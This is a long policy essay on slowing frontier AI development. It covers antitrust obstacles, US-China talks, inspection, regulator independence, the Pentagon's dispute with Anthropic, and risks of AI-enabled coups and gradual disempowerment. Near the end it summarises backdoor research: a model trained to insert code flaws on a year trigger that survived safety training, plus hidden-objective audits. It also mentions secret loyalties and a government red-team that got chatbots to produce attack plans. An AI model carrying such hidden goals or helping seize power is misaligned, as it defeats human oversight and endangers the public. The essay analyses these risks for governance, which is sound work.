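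His plan has three steps: evaluators embedded in every frontier developer, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among developers in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Only the first step requires nobody else's agreement. He insists that pacing does not mean halting training.

Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. A day later he added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Hassabis approved of the direction but thought the details still needed work. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but then said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes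 Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would do little about Amodei's first worry, since a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Zuckerberg did not endorse the call. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* summarises his argument that nobody buys a dangerous product, so developers have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour themselves. This is a fair point about harms to customers, but it is weaker for harms to bystanders, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which did not harm OpenAI's customers.

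Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further, telling CBS News, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else" (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*, The Free Press Journal). He added that Nvidia would never deliver anything unsafe. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts his call for speed with his advice a few weeks earlier that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two positions are compatible if he objects only to a general slowdown. Nvidia earns more when developers buy more chips.

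Trump refused to support a slowdown. On 14 September he telephoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference and held the phone to a microphone. Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* reports that Trump called for care but opposed slowing down because it could help China. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that he has also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

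### What the companies had done by December

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety research.

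| Proposal | Carried out by early December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Six METR researchers have had access at Anthropic since mid-October; OpenAI has promised the same | A federal duty to admit them |
| Shared limits in democracies | The White House accord, which is voluntary and deals mainly with controls and audits | A common limit on pace |
| Coordination with China | A dialogue, and a plan for a channel to report incidents | A limit on pace, and inspections |
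| A wait before new models help build others | Anthropic's 14 days | A rule for other developers |
| Slower training | Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January | A matching delay by rivals |

If a new generation of models took 120 days and no useful work happened during a wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12 per cent and a 90-day wait by 75 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because staff can keep working with the previous model.

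Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept their pace, six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic is using the time to improve security and has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

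Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026) points out, before putting further frontier releases on hold. The hold is a real sacrifice for Anthropic, and no rival has yet agreed to make a similar one.

### Why an agreement might be illegal

Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Act might rule out a coordinated pause, even one that outsiders could verify.

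American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or simply agreeing to limit output, as illegal whatever their effects. For others, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that an agreement to slow AI development could count as a limit on output, and that a good safety reason would probably not save it if a court saw it as only that. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding in an engineers' code of ethics. The engineers argued that low bids led to dangerous work, but the court replied that an argument against competition itself belonged before Congress.

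Antitrust lawyers disagree about how far this applies to AI. Clubic cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks preventing a catastrophe promotes competition and increases output. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the companies trapped themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on joint safety procedures and let slower releases follow.

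Companies can break the law by agreeing not to exceed a safety standard. Carmakers worked together on cleaner exhausts, then agreed to do no more than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. A common AI standard should therefore be a minimum that any developer may improve on.

On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that an illegal agreement to slow down had made their subscriptions less valuable. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely largely on the public replies to Amodei on 12 September. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The replies look like weak evidence of an agreement because none of them set a limit or a date, but a firm pledge would give future plaintiffs much stronger evidence.

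### Exemptions, guidance and a law

Amodei suggested that the government mediate between the companies or waive the antitrust rules. By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). The term "moat-digging" comes from FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who suspects that combining regulation with an exemption would protect the largest companies from newcomers.

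Officials have offered less than the companies wanted. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said any laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The department was reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a specific plan. A 2014 policy statement offers reassurance to companies sharing technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't cover agreements on development speed or release dates.

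An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, protects some joint research. Courts must weigh the benefits of the research, and companies that notify the government in advance risk paying only actual damages instead of triple damages. This would help developers that study safety together, but it offers little protection to those that agree to do less research.

The US government has granted antitrust exemptions for particular emergencies. In 2020 it used the Defense Production Act to let competing medical suppliers coordinate during the Covid-19 pandemic, under official supervision and for a limited time. An exemption for AI could work the same way, covering one published agreement rather than the industry's dealings in general.

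A law that slows every developer avoids most of the antitrust difficulty, because companies that obey it have not made an agreement with one another. They may also lobby for it together, since American courts protect joint petitions to the government. In the game, the law replaces the signatures. Amodei's waiting period would work this way for developers under American law, but not for those in China.

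### Talks between the United States and China

After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' published texts, which differ slightly. The American text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promises another exchange by November, while the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue". The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents it covers.

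In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the US and China to share good practices for testing models before release, but he announced no limit on development.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for warning each other. US federal law does not yet require such reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the US-China relationship currently allows.

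A slowdown would be much harder to agree on than a hotline, partly because a country that is behind may fear that slowing down will keep it behind. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. Chinese state media attacked his first essay for excluding China and protecting the American lead, and China Daily compared the plan to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". China won't sign if it prefers a race it might win to a joint slowdown, no matter how well inspectors can detect breaches.

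### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement on pace would require each side to know how many advanced chips the other has and where they are, what large training runs it has started, and whether it is using new models to build others. Each side would also need some assurance that the other was not hiding a large data centre.

Chips are probably the easiest part to check, because a large data centre uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, since the same machines can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Inspections would also have to be frequent. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 29 days to complete 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Inspectors who came once a year could miss that run unless they had reliable logs or monitoring equipment.

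Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rivals have checked each other's compliance before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors counted the missiles at the start, watched their destruction and made short-notice visits to listed sites. Each side also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to check what left. These inspections continued until 2001.

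The treaty shows that hostile governments will let each other's inspectors into very sensitive places when both want the agreement. But inspecting missiles was simpler than inspecting AI would be. The treaty banned a whole class of weapon, so finding a single banned missile after the deadline would have proved a breach. A speed limit on AI would let both sides keep their chips and use them for some purposes, so finding chips in use would not be enough to prove one. An AI inspector might also see secrets worth billions to a competitor. And the missile talks took six years, long enough for several generations of AI models to be replaced.

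The treaty failed on all three conditions for a lasting pledge. The United States accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and inspections had ended long before. China had never signed and was free to build such missiles, which American officials gave as another reason to leave. Leaving required only six months' notice, and the United States was out by August 2019. Still, the treaty lasted 31 years, and an AI agreement would be useful even if it lasted only three.

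### The case for speed

People can die if slower AI development delays new treatments. Amodei, who wants to slow down, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so a one-year delay to a treatment that would save a tenth of them would mean about a million preventable deaths. Slowing down could also reduce economic output. The world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so delaying a 1 per cent gain by a year would cost over $1 trillion.

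These figures are upper limits in one respect, because clinical trials take years however clever the model is, and scientists could keep using existing models during a slowdown. The million deaths would also have to be weighed against the deaths a slowdown prevents. With 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay would break even if it reduced the chance of everybody dying by about one in 8,000. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts that chance above 10 per cent within a decade. Huang put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate could justify the delay even if it reduced the risk only slightly, while someone who accepts Huang's would see no benefit to offset the million deaths.

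The military argument is that the country with the best models may gain a decisive advantage in cyberattacks, intelligence and weapons. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules for everyone else. This is a good reason not to slow down so much that they lose the lead, but it doesn't rule out using part of the lead to work on safety. A faster American developer may not extend the US lead if its secrets leak. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing models' weights, in which case each American advance would also help China. Anthropic's six-week delay is partly meant to protect the next model from theft.

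A careful developer that falls behind also loses influence over how others build AI. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which good safety practices attract staff and customers and rivals have to copy them. He admits that this works less well for a company that isn't the leader, though it still works, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the strategy because, he argues, Anthropic's attempt to lead makes others race towards superintelligence as well. Falling behind is the best objection to slowing down alone, but it has much less force against a rule that binds every serious competitor, because careful developers would then keep their place.

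### Who may accept these costs

The table lists payoffs only for the developers. It omits patients who wait longer for a cure and bystanders whom a rushed model harms. A private agreement that raised each company's payoff from 1 to 3 would solve the companies' problem, but it could make these people better or worse off without giving them a say.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes Amodei's admission that competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. The subscribers who sued the companies make a similar complaint about "private self-serving agreements". Amodei partly agrees, writing that society must have a say and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate.

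But the public didn't choose the companies' present speed either. When executives race, they accept risks on behalf of strangers, just as they would accept delays on behalf of patients if they slowed down. A company may slow down on its own, as it may postpone any product, but a joint slowdown removes the public's alternatives, so it needs authority from outside the industry.

A legislature is the obvious body to authorize a slowdown, because it can hear from patients, military officials and small companies as well as from developers, and voters can replace its members. It could publish the terms, set an expiry date and require evidence that the time was well used. A citizens' assembly could advise it on how much delay people would accept for a given gain in safety, which existing polls do not show.

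Trump's refusal can more fairly be called a public decision than a private pact could, because voters elected him and Congress can overrule him. But he can veto a bill limiting the pace of AI development, and unless Congress overrides him or persuades him to sign, American developers will keep setting that pace themselves.

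## How the controllers are kept in check

A public body with enough power to stop a frontier developer can misuse that power, or fail to use it because it has come to favour the industry. Some of these failures are old and well documented, while others would become possible only with much more capable AI.

### A regulator that promoted its industry

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) two conflicting duties. It had to help private companies build a nuclear power industry, and it had to license their reactors and keep the public safe. In 1965 its experts updated an earlier estimate of the damage a severe reactor accident could do. The new estimate was much higher, partly because reactors had become larger, and the AEC kept it from the public until 1973. By 1971, tests on a small model of a reactor had raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water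 would reach an overheating core. At hearings that began in 1972, specialists from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they shared those doubts.

The AEC had tried to separate the two jobs internally. From 1961 its licensing staff had their own director, but he answered to the same commissioners who were promoting reactors. The congressional committee that supervised the commission was also enthusiastic about nuclear power, so it did little to correct the bias. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency took over development.

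The split removed the formal conflict, but many of the same people kept doing the work. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. A regulator with no duty to promote may also become too cautious, because people blame it for accidents but not for power stations that never get built. The NRC approved no new reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012, although high costs and weak demand explain much of that gap.

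Governments now have similarly mixed duties towards AI. Kornbluh objects that the federal testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department. She accuses the department of failing to act for a year on Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting AI chips to China. The department also promotes exports of American AI, and since 2025 it has held a stake of roughly 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to a ministry that is also supposed to help the technology industry grow.

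Buying AI creates a milder conflict of interest than promoting it. A ministry wants the models it buys to work, so it has a reason to test them. But once its staff depend on a model, it also has a reason not to order that model offline.

The history of the Atomic Energy Commission suggests that an agency that neither promotes AI nor buys much of it should run the tests and hold the power to order a stop. Adam Hamilton, a senator-elect from Kansas, has proposed an AI regulator modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Kornbluh would also let citizens sue to enforce the rules, as American environmental laws do, so that a captured agency couldn't simply ignore violations.

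### Pressure without a published standard

Officials may not need a law to get what they want from a company. The Cato Institute objects that AI companies' duties have multiplied in 2026 while nobody has defined the government's role. No agency is responsible for judging whether companies keep their commitments, and no threshold determines when they have broken them. Yet Emil Michael, the vice-chair of the White House task force on "super intelligence", has said the administration would probably use export controls again, as it did in June, against a company that does not "cooperate".

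Cato calls this jawboning, in which officials use threats to get a company to agree. The company can't tell what would satisfy the officials, and a court has little to review if they publish no reasons. Cato mainly fears censorship, because officials could call a model dangerous when their real objection is to its politics. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already intends to treat ideological bias in AI as possible consumer deception.

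American courts have ruled against informal pressure before. In the 1950s, Rhode Island created a commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. It had no power to ban anything, but one distributor stopped selling the listed books after visits from the police. The Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that this was unconstitutional censorship. Such pressure can be hard to prove, though. In 2024 the Court dismissed a case about officials who had pressed social-media companies to remove posts, because the plaintiffs couldn't trace particular removals to particular officials.

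Cato is right about the missing standards but goes too far in claiming that companies cannot go to court. Anthropic sued twice in March, with Cato's support. Informal contact is also useful when an official learns of a flaw and wants a company to fix it the same day. Officials could keep this flexibility if the law made them record each request in writing, name the power they would use if the company refused, and publish the record once the danger had passed.

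### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's lawsuits produced an unusually detailed record of a government threatening an AI company. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person deciding to. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

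That autumn the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them as well. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

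Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. A manufacturer that used Claude only to answer customers' questions would have had to give up either Claude or its defence work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in its March injunction that the government had never before given the supply-chain label to an American company.

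The formal decision came on 3 March, supported by a four-page memorandum from Michael, who is also an under secretary at the Pentagon. It called Anthropic a "hostile party". The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results:

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
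|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 law on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Do good intentions matter? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon violate free speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | The label and the February orders were unlawful | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it |

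In California, Judge Rita Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model with opaque inner workings.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's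 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could probably treat any large developer as a risk, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. It would also have to find that excluding the company was necessary and that nothing milder would do. Seventeen former national security officials have asked the full appeals court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their complaint that Hegseth announced his decision four days before the formal finding, which they call "conclusion first and justification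 later". The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

### Who should limit what the military does with AI

Hegseth said in a public statement that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the fate of their armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This democratic argument resembles Dahl's case against guardianship.

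Thayer (2026) makes a practical argument on the same side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing that a military can't plan properly if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If he described the meeting correctly, that was a bad idea, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to respond.

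In the company's favour, a developer knows where its model fails. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly because he thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for them. A limit to "lawful" use is also weak when the law is out of date. American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into detailed files on millions of people. Officials usually decide for themselves what is lawful, sometimes in secret. The Pentagon can even rewrite its own directive requiring human judgement over the use of force.

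Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate refusing to sell a product from controlling it after the sale. A company should be free to refuse, and the Pentagon should be free to buy elsewhere, as Lin agreed. The government shouldn't be able to ruin a company for declining a contract. A supplier shouldn't be able to switch off a weapon system during a battle, and Anthropic had no technical means of doing so.

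Lasting limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons belong in a statute. A company's limits don't bind its rivals, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Until Congress acts, a refusal like Anthropic's at least makes officials explain publicly what they want to do. But relying on such refusals permanently would be a poor arrangement, because voters have no say in the limits a company sets.

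### Agencies that answer to the president

An independent regulator could hold both the company and the Pentagon to such a statute, but American law has recently made independence much harder to create. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that on 29 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The ruling overturned a 1935 decision that had let Congress limit the grounds for dismissal to inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that anyone who writes rules for private companies, judges violations or sues offenders is using that power and must answer to him. An AI regulator would need all three powers.

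On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, keep her job for now. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that ruling as narrow. The Court justified the Federal Reserve's protection by its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would not have.

Chief Justice John Roberts defended the result on democratic grounds. The Texas Standard quotes him as saying that officials remain accountable to the president, and the president to the people, only if the president can remove those officials. This is the delegation chain in its simplest form. But a second-term president cannot seek re-election, and he could protect a friendly developer or punish a critic by dismissing one official. In late November Trump threatened to have the Securities and Exchange Commission, also once considered independent, make "Super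 Intelligence" the mandatory name for AI.

Kornbluh wants an AI agency to have its own source of money, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does. The bureau gets its budget from the Federal Reserve, so Congress can't cut off its money each year. But separate funding is of little use if the president chooses the person who requests it. In February 2025 the bureau's acting head, whom Trump had appointed, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter, and he ordered most of its work to stop.

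An earlier Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), weakened agencies in relation to judges by telling judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The case is relevant to AI companies because it concerned embedded observers. Congress had let officials place observers on fishing boats but hadn't clearly decided who should pay for them on herring boats. The agency made the owners pay up to about $710 a day, and they sued. Under the old doctrine, courts would have accepted any reasonable reading by the agency. Now, if Congress requires evaluators inside AI companies but leaves open who pays them or what they may see, a judge will decide, perhaps years later. Congress can prevent this by writing the answer into the law or by expressly authorising the agency to choose.

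The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could restrain a president who controls an agency by requiring a quorum before the agency acts, or a majority large enough that at least one member from the other party has to agree. These rules suit an agency that might do too much, but they are risky for AI, where an agency that can't act leaves developers unsupervised. When Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lost its quorum and couldn't decide cases for most of the year.

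Safety rules would be sturdier if they stayed in force without a new vote and a quorum were needed only to relax them. State enforcement would also help, because the president can't dismiss a state's attorney general.

### Sun Yat-sen's power of control

Other constitutions deal with the problem more directly. Sun Yat-sen, the first president of the Republic of China, wanted five branches of government instead of three. One would hold a power of "control", modeled on the imperial inspectors who had watched over China's bureaucracy. Bogiatzis-Gibbons explains that Sun didn't trust legislatures to censure and impeach officials, because they would do it too often when the president came from another party and never when he came from their own.

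Taiwan's constitution includes such a branch, the Control Yuan. It can audit the government, censure or impeach officials and require agencies to correct faults. An impeachment goes to a disciplinary court, so the investigators don't also impose the punishment. Sun wanted voters to elect its members, but today the president nominates them and the legislature approves them. This lets the other branches disable it. From 2005 to 2008 the Control Yuan had no members because the opposition-controlled legislature wouldn't consider the president's nominees.

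Bogiatzis-Gibbons would give similar powers to the supervisor he proposes for the government's own use of AI. Within limits set by law, the supervisor could end a particular use, restrict where officials deploy a system or require changes to its development. He accepts that few countries will add a branch of government, so he suggests an agency instead. The legislature would appoint its board, and members could be removed only for good cause. It might also have to include representatives of groups with a stake in the outcome. Such an agency could have examined the Pentagon's plans for Claude, including the secret ones, so the decision would not have been left to Hegseth or Amodei.

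His version wouldn't survive in the United States if the body could give binding orders. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that Congress can't appoint officials who enforce the law, and the Slaughter decision now rules out most protection from dismissal. But Congress can have its own investigators. The head of the Government Accountability Office serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. Kornbluh reports that in November the office's staff posed as attackers and got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid. The office could test the government's own AI systems the same way. It would have information and independence but couldn't order a stop, so it would depend on Congress to act on what it found.

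### Using AI to seize power

These institutions work only if the people who carry out orders respect them. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Commanders didn't carry out his orders to drag legislators out of the building, and within three hours 190 legislators had voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon, partly credited soldiers and police who had obeyed him only half-heartedly.

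Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. If machines could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group could take over without their cooperation. A head of state might deploy military AI that obeys him personally. The leaders of an AI company might train a secret loyalty into a model that governments and armies later adopt. Or a few people might keep exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons and planning.

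Secret loyalties are the easiest part of this argument to test today. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find a goal that researchers had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. These few experiments can't show how well a skilled conspirator would hide a loyalty, but they suggest that auditors need much more access than a customer has.

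Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to agree that AI systems will refuse to help anyone take power illegally, whoever gives the order. They also recommend audits for hidden loyalties, several suppliers for military AI, and wider access to the most capable systems so that no small group has them to itself. The appeals court's reading of "manipulate" makes the agreement on refusals harder in America, because a model trained to refuse an unlawful order from the Pentagon has restrictions built in.

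One can object that no existing AI could replace an army, and that rival companies, foreign governments and ordinary citizens would have AI too. The argument also relies on scenarios, since nobody has yet attempted such a coup. These are reasons to doubt that the danger is close, but weak reasons to reject the less demanding safeguards, which are easier to introduce before armed forces depend on these systems.

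A more serious objection is that some measures against dangerous AI would increase the risk of capture. For example, merging all the frontier projects into one would make them easier to inspect, but anyone seeking control would then need to capture only one organisation. This is a good reason to prefer several supervised developers to a single national project.

### Losing influence without a coup

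*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose control without anyone plotting to take it. States, companies and cultures serve people partly because of votes and laws, but also because they need people's work, taxes and military service. If AI supplied these more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to respond to human wishes. The effects could also spread from companies to governments. Companies that earned most of their money without workers could spend it on changing the law, and a government that depended on their taxes might welcome the change.

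In 2024 individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84 per cent of US federal revenue, most of it from wages. If AI companies' profits replaced those wages, the government would depend for much of its revenue on a few firms it is also supposed to regulate.

Oil states offer a rough comparison. Political scientists have found that governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less democratic, perhaps because they don't have to bargain with taxpayers. Norway is an exception. It was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and it remained one, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive taxpayers' loss of bargaining power.

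Retired people are a second reason for doubt, because they do little paid work and still have great influence in most democracies. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retired people live among workers on whom the state still depends, and that no country has tried democracy with almost nobody working. People may also keep finding jobs that machines don't do, as they have after earlier waves of automation. The long-term risk seems plausible, but the argument doesn't show how much automation would be too much.

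The safeguards are slow and mostly familiar. Governments could track how much of their revenue comes from a few AI companies, limit those companies' political spending, and spread ownership of AI widely enough that most households receive some of the income. Governments have to introduce these measures while voters still have the power to insist on them.

### What the checks cost in time

Every extra check takes time. Anthropic got its first injunction 17 days after it sued, the California judgment after 171 days and the Washington ruling after 200. A company with cash reserves can tolerate a three-week wait, but 200 days is long enough for a developer to release another generation of models, and small companies might not survive that long.

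Adding overseers helps only if they don't all miss the same abuses. Suppose each of three overseers misses one abuse in four. If they are independent, all three will miss about one abuse in 64 (0.25³). If the same president can dismiss all of them, they may ignore the same abuses, and the share that all three miss could be close to one in four. Adding overseers can also add delay, but less if they work at the same time. Three one-week reviews then take one week instead of three.

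Overseers can avoid some delay by scheduling some checks independently of releases. Axios quotes former OpenAI director Helen Toner warning that companies will rush any test they must finish before a launch. She suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, whether or not a launch is coming.

An emergency shutdown can be reviewed afterward, since someone can switch the model back on. But giving an AI system control of weapons, or using it to watch a whole population, should require approval beforehand, because the system may be used against the people who would have to reverse the decision.

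Adding more overseers still leaves the question of who checks the last one. In his 2007 Nobel lecture, the economist Leonid Hurwicz pointed out that the chain doesn't have to end, because guardians can watch one another in a circle. American government is supposed to work roughly like this. Judges can overrule a president, who nominates judges with the Senate's consent. Congress can rewrite both laws the Pentagon used against Anthropic, and voters can replace Congress, as they did in November.

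Voters' power is also limited. Trump's election didn't entitle him to punish a company for its opinions, because the First Amendment binds even majorities, and changing it would take the approval of three-quarters of the states.
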